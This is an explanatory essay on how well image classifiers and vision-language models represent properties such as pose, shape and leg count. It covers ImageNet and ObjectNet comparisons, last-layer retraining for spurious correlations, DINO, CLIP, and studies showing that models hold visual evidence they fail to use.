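Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, suggest that ImageNet is too uniform because the workers who selected its photographs saw each one before accepting it, and so could favour pictures that looked typical of the class. To test this, the researchers built LAIONet, a collection of 822,000 images from 915 ImageNet classes, by searching the captions of 400 million images from the web. A caption such as "our beagle at the beach" gives little information about pose or lighting, so choosing by caption should allow more variety.

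Images of the same class were indeed less alike in LAIONet, and networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate there. These networks also did worse on classes with more varied images. Some LAIONet images may have wrong labels because captions can be misleading. But CLIP, the network trained on images and text, had nearly the same accuracy on both collections, which suggests that LAIONet isn't simply harder or more mislabelled. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge, however, that CLIP may have had an advantage because it helped select the LAIONet images.

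### Chairs on their backs

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to control properties that were not controlled in ImageNet. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each person a room, a way to turn the object and one of three camera angles. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, including chairs lying on their backs and teapots seen from above. ImageNet also includes 113 of those kinds.

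Six ImageNet networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores remained large.

Rotation, viewpoint and background explain only part of this gap. Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, pointed out that many of the photographs show several objects, while an ImageNet classifier can name only one. He drew a box around the right object in 18,574 photographs and showed the networks only what was inside the box. This raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points in his own tests. In one comparison, accuracy on bananas rose from about 27% to 70%.

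Borji didn't have access to Barbu and colleagues' code, and his scores on the full photographs were lower than theirs. The improvement over their published results was therefore only 10 to 15 points. He estimated that even if cropping added a generous 30 points to those results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain. He also found some wrong labels and some photographs of objects he thought people would struggle to recognise.

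The cropped photographs are better evidence about pose and viewpoint than the full ones, but cropping removes most of the unfamiliar background as well as competing objects. It is therefore unclear how much each of these changes contributes to the banana result.

The large drops in accuracy also date from 2019 and were measured on networks trained only on ImageNet, so they aren't a limit on what image classifiers can do. In 2022, Jiahui Yu and colleagues at Google reported that CoCa, a much larger network trained on images and text, correctly classified 82.7% of ObjectNet images and 80.7% of the re-collected ImageNet photographs, without training on either.

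ObjectNet records each object's intended rotation, so researchers could in principle also use it to test whether a network represents rotation. But its licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on the photographs, which rules out training a linear probe on them. ObjectNet's published scores therefore show when an unusual rotation disturbs the class decision, but not whether the network has lost information about the rotation.

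### Sorting mistakes by property

The annotations that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues made for ImageNet's own photographs allow a finer analysis. An annotator compared each validation photograph with three typical ones of the same class, which were those that a 50-layer ResNet had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator then marked which of the 16 factors made the photograph different. The researchers picked out the most important factor for each photograph and calculated

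$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on photographs with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the network makes mistakes twice as often when the factor is present.

A vision transformer with an overall accuracy of 84% was wrong about a third of the time on photographs where the object had an unusual texture, was partly hidden by another object, or was an unusual variety of its class. Its error rate for each of these groups was between 2.02 and 2.11 times its overall error rate of 16%. For a 50-layer ResNet, the error rate on objects that looked smaller than usual was about 1.5 times the overall rate. Unusual lighting caused less trouble for most networks.

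Pose had a ratio below 1, so networks were better than average on photographs that differed from the typical ones mainly in pose. This is compatible with ObjectNet's results because the two tests cover different ranges of poses, and ImageNet-X can measure only the variation that ImageNet contains. Annotators marked a difference in pose or position in around 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and the training photographs vary in similar ways. They include many dogs sitting, running and lying down, but few upside-down chairs.

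Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original labels with corrected ones and found that the labels were least reliable for the factors that gave the best networks the most trouble. Some of the networks' apparent weakness on texture or unusual varieties may therefore come from wrong labels. Also, only one person annotated each photograph, and a network chose the typical photographs used to define "unusual".

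Even so, the annotations revealed a side effect that overall accuracy would have hidden. Training a 50-layer ResNet with stronger colour jitter reduced its errors on unusual colours and dark photographs, as intended, but raised its share of errors on unusual poses. Stronger random cropping helped with pose and partly visible objects but hurt performance on unusual varieties. These gains and losses partly cancel out in overall accuracy.

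### When accuracy is a good guide

Benchmark accuracy is still useful. Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of networks hardly changed on their new photographs, and Barbu and colleagues found that ObjectNet scores rose along with ImageNet scores. In the ImageNet-X study, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well across 209 networks. Methods meant to improve robustness brought no clear gain beyond what overall accuracy predicted, but training on more data did help.

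Accuracy can also predict success on new tasks. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other collections of photographs. ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on the other collections at 0.99 when they trained only a new output layer, and at 0.96 when they retrained the whole network. The 0.99 correlation held only if the networks had been trained the same way. Some common additions to training improved ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the penultimate layer much less useful on other collections, as did the loss functions that greatly reduced accuracy on car models.

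These strong correlations come from comparing very different networks. The accuracies in the study by Recht and colleagues ranged from about 21% to 83%, and across that range, almost any sensible test would rank AlexNet below a 152-layer ResNet. Small differences in accuracy are a less reliable way to rank networks. PNASNet-5 Large ranked first on the original photographs and third on the new ones, while NASNet-A Large moved from fourth to first. Nearly equal accuracy can also hide wide differences on the worst group, as it did across runs in the Waterbirds experiment of 2026.

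Benchmark accuracy can also rank networks correctly while overstating how well they will do on new photographs. A network with 78% accuracy on ImageNet was very likely to beat one with 74% on the re-collected photographs, but it would have scored below 78% there. The 2025 LAIONet results suggest that this loss doesn't necessarily shrink as networks improve. Most of the highly accurate networks lost at least 10 points, near the top of the range of losses, whereas in 2019 the better networks had tended to lose slightly less than the weaker ones. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, lost a little less accuracy.

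Nearly all of this evidence compares accuracy on one set of class names with accuracy on another. Accuracy is a less certain guide to how well a network represents properties that no label names, because training on labels made such properties easier to read from Hong and colleagues' network but harder to read from Hermann and Lampinen's networks.

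## Does richer training remove the problem?

An engineer who wants an ImageNet network to report which way a beagle is facing can add an output, add labels for direction, or train the whole network by another method. A new output is enough if the network already represents the direction, but it can't recover information about direction that earlier layers have lost.

### A new output layer

The remedy that takes the least computation leaves all the filters unchanged and trains 2,049 new constants to turn the 2,048 numbers in the representation $h$ into "left" or "right". A linear probe does the same calculation, so if a probe scores well on new photographs, we can keep it as a permanent output.

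Retraining the output layer can also make a network rely less on a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network in the ordinary way, so it learns the shortcut. They then replace its output layer with one trained on a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

To see how this can work, suppose a network represents each photograph of a bird by only two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The output layer gives them weights of 1 and 2, and the network answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. For a duck on land, the total is

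$$1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$$

and the network calls the duck a landbird. If half of each kind of bird appears on each background, the second number no longer helps to predict the label, so a retrained layer might use weights of 1 and 0. The duck's total is then 1 and the answer is right, although the representation hasn't changed. Real networks can come fairly close to this picture. On the Waterbirds images, where birds usually appear on the matching background, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a photograph's logits were roughly the sum of the logits for the bird and those for the background.

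They also checked that the network had learned about the birds despite the backgrounds. They trained a 50-layer ResNet, starting from ImageNet weights, on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey.

The table shows the results with a new output layer on the standard version of Waterbirds and on CelebA. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training photographs showed blond men.

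| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because the averages weight each group by its share of the training photographs, and the shortcut works on most of those. Someone who compared the networks by average accuracy alone would have kept the old output layers.

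Kirichenko and colleagues had less success with texture. They took a 50-layer ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and retrained only its output layer on the repainted images that Geirhos and colleagues had used to make texture useless. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the repainted images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. The original features evidently contained some information about shape that the old output layer had underused. But reweighting those features couldn't produce most of the change, so the earlier layers had to learn something new.

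A further experiment shows when the method is likely to fail. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck, in its bottom half. In training, the digit always matched the correct answer for the bottom half. The network came to rely on the digit alone, and its accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images was 0%. If the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new classifier could still recover it well from the frozen features. For cars and trucks, it could do this only if some of the training images were mismatched, though 1% was enough. This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easy clue can stop a network from learning a harder one.

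The method also needs somebody to identify the shortcut and collect images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. A 2023 follow-up by Qiu and colleagues avoids collecting these images by retraining on randomly withheld ones and giving more weight to those with a high loss. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried the original method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the network remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

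### Labels for more properties

If the network has lost the direction, its filters have to change. The most direct way to change them is to label the direction and train the whole network to predict it along with the class. With several such properties, or *attributes*, the loss becomes

$$L = -\ln p_y + \lambda \sum_a L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the cross-entropy loss for attribute $a$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count compared with the class.

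Training on 1,000 classes can directly shape at most 999 directions of the penultimate layer, and each yes-or-no attribute can add one more. If the attribute is whether a beagle faces left, a network that represented left-facing and right-facing beagles identically could only guess, so the loss would stay high until the filters distinguished them. Attribute labels can therefore restore information the network had lost, as well as supply a missing output.

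In both Hermann and Lampinen's experiments and the position tests on VGG16, a property was generally easier to read from the network when the training labels depended on it. But adding a label for a dog's direction may not make the colour of its lead any easier to read.

Attribute labels are also expensive, and the ImageNet-X annotations cover less than 1% of ImageNet's training photographs. People also wouldn't think to label some features, such as a second tail on a dog, until a classifier had failed on them.

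### Training without labels

*Self-supervised* training avoids this cost by making up a task from the images themselves. In DINO, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, two copies of a network look at different random crops of the same photograph. One copy, the student, learns to produce the same output as the other, the teacher. If $q$ is the teacher's list of probabilities for crop $x_1$ and $p$ is the student's for crop $x_2$, the loss is

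$$L = -\sum_k q_k(x_1) \ln p_k(x_2)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the teacher's output in place of the label. The outputs have no names, so $k$ doesn't stand for "beagle" or any other category a person chose. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. The loss could become very small if both copies gave the same output for every photograph, so DINO also adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent this.

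One crop of the lawn photograph might show the beagle's head and another its back legs. To produce matching outputs, the network has to find something it can infer from both crops, and the kind of animal is a good candidate. DINO has no labels to make the colour of the lead irrelevant, but it also mirrors crops and shifts their colours at random, so an output that depends on direction or hue raises the loss. The designer's choice of alterations decides which properties the output should ignore, much as a list of classes does.

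This pressure applies to the output, as it does with labels. Researchers usually discard DINO's last few layers and use the representation before them, where the direction may still be present. The training doesn't guarantee that it is, so they still need a probe to check.

People influence self-supervised training through the choice of photographs, too. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that training without labels can still involve human supervision. A photographer decides to centre the object, and whoever builds the dataset decides to keep the picture. In Lao's ordinary image search examples, the top results for "tiger" mostly show the animal in a few standard poses in the centre of the frame, and many of the cups in the results for "cup" have their handles on the right. Two searches are only an illustration, but a network that has rarely seen a tiger from above has had little chance to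 learn what one looks like from there.

Lao also compares networks from the DINO family by how accurately a linear classifier can name ImageNet classes from their features. Accuracy rose with the number of training photographs when the photographs centred on an object, but dropped when the training pictures were more general. The test may explain part of the drop, since ImageNet's photographs usually centre on an object. Lao accepts that some useful assumptions, such as those about geometry and motion, don't come from human preferences, and mainly wants researchers to state which assumptions their methods depend on.

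### Training on captions

A caption can mention the lead, the lawn and the pose all at once. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned from 400 million images with accompanying text. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. For a batch of $N$ images and their captions, CLIP computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

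$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

which is low if the image resembles its own caption much more than the other $N-1$. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from captions to images.

OpenAI used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Picking one caption out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, compared with about 10 for picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The difference at each step is modest, but the competing captions change from batch to batch, so different properties become useful at different times.

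A property helps the network match an image to its caption only if it distinguishes that caption from the others in the batch. If the caption is "our beagle on its red lead in the garden" and the only other beagle in the batch is "asleep on the sofa", the network can find the right caption from the breed and the garden, without using the lead. Training does even less to teach the network properties that captions leave out. People seldom mention that a dog faces left, and almost nobody writes that it has four legs.

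CLIP makes it much easier to add an output. We can give the text network the phrase "a photo of a beagle" and use the list of numbers it produces as the weights for "beagle", instead of training new ones. We could also try "a dog facing left", though this works only if the text and image networks learned from the training captions to connect those words with the direction a dog faces.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a representation needs if such outputs are to work on new combinations of familiar properties. Training photographs often show a cat on a person, for example, but rarely a person on a cat. Suppose we train linear outputs for breed and colour on only some combinations, and require them to be right on all the others and to give the same probabilities whichever combinations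 we chose. Uselis and colleagues proved that, for properties with two possible values and under standard training, the representation must then be a sum of separate parts:

$$h = u_{\text{breed}} + u_{\text{colour}}$$

The change from one breed to another must also be at right angles to the change from one colour to another, so that changing a dog's colour doesn't change its predicted breed.

CLIP, the similar network SigLIP, and DINO all had this structure to some extent, and those with more of it tended to do better on unseen combinations. This is only a correlation, but it is encouraging for properties that appear in unusual combinations. Uselis and colleagues point out that a simple list of properties doesn't record which property belongs to which object, or how objects relate in space. "Red", "brown", "dog" and "lead" could describe a brown dog on a red lead or a red dog on a brown one.

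### Captions against labels

Caption training or self-supervision might make pose, number and position easier to read than training on labels does. A fair test would hold the network and the photographs fixed and change only the training signal. The two comparisons below do this, but for other properties.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, started with two identical vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They trained one to name 200 bird species from photographs and the other to help a language model write descriptions of the same photographs. Then they trained both to name the species. Finally, they mapped the parts of each photograph that most influenced each network.

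The network trained on descriptions didn't name the birds more accurately, but its maps showed more weight on parts such as the beak and wings and less on the background. The same happened with cats and dogs. The descriptions covered the birds' appearance and deliberately left out the background, which may explain some of the improvement. The maps also show only where the network's evidence lies, so we can't tell from more weight on a wing whether the network records that the wing is open.

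*TractoGraphVLM* (Marthi Krishna Kumar, Mendola and Shmuel, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, though its networks were trained on three-dimensional graphs of nerve fibre bundles in the brain instead of pictures. Linear probes recovered the side of the brain and the broad family of fibres more accurately after training with text than after training on the names of 78 bundles alone.

The captions stated both properties, so the result shows only that a network can learn what its captions contain. The captions also depended largely on the bundle's name, so they added little information about any particular brain. They may help by showing which classes have something in common. For example, nothing in the labels connects two bundles on the left side, but both bundles' captions include the word "left".

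### More in the network than in the answer

Later vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. An image network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, another layer converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. A user can therefore ask the model which way the beagle is facing.

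In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested what such models retain about properties they weren't asked about. The researchers showed three models computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects and asked only whether a certain object, such as a blue sphere, was present, requiring a one-word reply. They then trained linear probes on the internal states that produced this word and on the logits the language model gives to possible words. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the object was present.

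| Property | Guessing | Best internal layer | Two logits ("yes" and "no") | 30 to 40 highest logits | Several hundred logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Size of the object | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 87% |
| Position in a 3-by-3 grid | 11% | 37% | 11% | 18% | 35% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

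The high figures for colour need some care because the probe could often pick up the colour from the question. However, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that probes also did better than chance on properties the question hadn't mentioned. No question gave the object's position or the number of other objects, so those two rows are the clearest evidence that the model kept information it didn't need. The probe's estimate of the number was off by only 0.6 on average, but position was much harder to recover, even from the best layer.

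The "yes" and "no" logits revealed almost none of this, but the longer lists revealed a lot. Many companies show customers the 20 highest logits, and probes restricted to those could still predict many properties better than chance. Fedzechkina and colleagues regard this as a privacy risk, because a picture may contain details that the system's owner believes are hidden. The same result is useful to an engineer who wants another output from the model.

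### Errors with the evidence present

The models in that experiment had no reason to report the extra properties. A model asked for the colour of a traffic light does have a reason, but it may answer "green" while its internal states indicate red. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens. They asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded photographs.

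For each wrong answer, the researchers looked for the right one in the model's representations of the image patches. Both models process the image before the question, so these representations can't depend on what the user asks. The researchers passed each patch's representation through the language model's output layer, which ranks every word in its vocabulary. If the traffic light was red, for example, they calculated the share of competing colour words that ranked below "red". They did this at every layer and gave the scores to a simple classifier, which predicted whether evidence for red was present. They used a second probe to check that the model had located the object.

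Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These figures could be too high if the probes sometimes find evidence that isn't there. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the evidence is really missing, and $r$ the chance that the probes then correctly find nothing. They must find nothing in at least $m \times r$ of all the errors, so

$$m \le \frac{\text{share of errors in which the probes find nothing}}{r}$$

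To estimate $r$, Veikherman and colleagues covered the object with noise and counted how often the probes found nothing. The object was still partly visible, so the true $r$ should be higher, which makes the estimate cautious. The probes had found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. After the correction, the evidence could be missing in up to 22.5% of them, so it was present in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, the lower limit was 61.0%.

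The researchers also tested whether the models could use this evidence better. They increased how much the patches showing the object influenced the language model's processing of the text. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. In some of them, the patches may have contained equally strong evidence for a wrong answer, such as "wood" for a glass table with wooden legs. The method also needs someone to mark the object in advance, so it isn't yet a practical fix.

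The two models are small and no longer new. Colour, material and shape may also be easier to represent than number or pose, so a larger share of the errors on number and pose could come from lost information.

### Five-legged dogs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether models could count features in pictures much like the one of the beagle with a second tail. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals (23 birds and 68 mammals) and rejected any picture in which the extra leg wasn't clear. They also changed logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Then they asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

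The models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% on questions about legs. About 94% of the wrong answers about legs gave the animal's normal number. The models also did badly on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged puma was an animal with four legs.

A linear probe could read the number of legs from the image networks of vision-language models with 95.26% accuracy. This suggests that the image network passes on information about the extra leg and the language model overrides it with what it has learned about animals. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders can't probe commercial models, so the probed networks presumably came from other, open ones. The probe might also have detected traces that the generator left around the added leg, rather than the number of legs.

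The background helps a model recognise a familiar subject, so removing it is a useful test. Doing so raised average accuracy across all the tasks from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that followed the usual expectation fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%. Expectations therefore explain many of the errors, but some seem to come from difficulty with counting itself. Two models specially trained in counting reached 36.02% on the full pictures, more than twice the average of the five leading models.

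Vo and colleagues also tried telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the image, but this barely helped. As the models reasoned longer, their accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40%, then declined.

Several later studies found the same pattern. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, from Vo and colleagues' collection. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the altered picture. The question was the same both times, so its wording can't explain why the model missed the change. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that several widely used models did about 37% worse on pictures that contradict common sense than on regular ones.

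*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) shows how much the problem depends on the kind of picture. The table gives results on altered pictures for two large models released in 2025.

| Subject of the question | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: usual answer | Claude Sonnet 4: correct | Claude Sonnet 4: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 57.7% | 36.5% | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| Counting | 15.1% | 84.5% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
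| Fashion | 44.3% | 54.5% | 42.6% | 56.0% |
| Industry | 85.1% | 14.5% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| Medical | 31.5% | 66.3% | 41.5% | 56.8% |

GPT-5 was right about most of the altered industrial pictures, so it wasn't simply ignoring the images. But it was wrong about most of the other altered pictures that required counting. Nearly all its wrong answers matched the usual answer in every subject.

These scores may not describe the best models in autumn 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are more than a year old, the models that Vo and colleagues mainly tested are older still, and their successors may do much better. Because the pictures and questions from 2025 are public, a higher score could also come partly from training on similar examples, so new alterations would make a better test.

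### Which failures have shrunk

Richer training has helped most with missing outputs. A vision-language model will answer a question about which way a beagle is facing without anyone having to add an output for it. But a wrong answer is easier to miss, because a fluent reply looks the same whether or not it depends on the picture.

Some shortcuts have weakened too. Retrained output layers rely less on backgrounds, and CLIP came closest to matching people when Burgert and colleagues disrupted the shapes in photographs. But a language model brings a new shortcut. If it has learned that dogs have four legs, it can give the right leg count for almost every photograph of a dog without checking the image. The misleading cue can therefore come from text the model learned from before it received the picture, whereas in a classifier it is usually in the image.

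Failing to use information from an image has become a more serious fault with vision-language models. A classifier can ignore an animal's second tail and still name the breed correctly, but a vision-language model that answers "one" when asked to count the tails has failed at the task. It may fail even when its image network clearly represents the second tail. In that case, a better image network wouldn't fix the error, because what has to change is how the language model uses the image.

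It is less clear whether richer training reduces the loss of information. Linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B recovered an object's position poorly, though a more complex probe might do better. Without a label-trained network tested on the same scenes, we can't tell whether training with language preserved more of this information or less.
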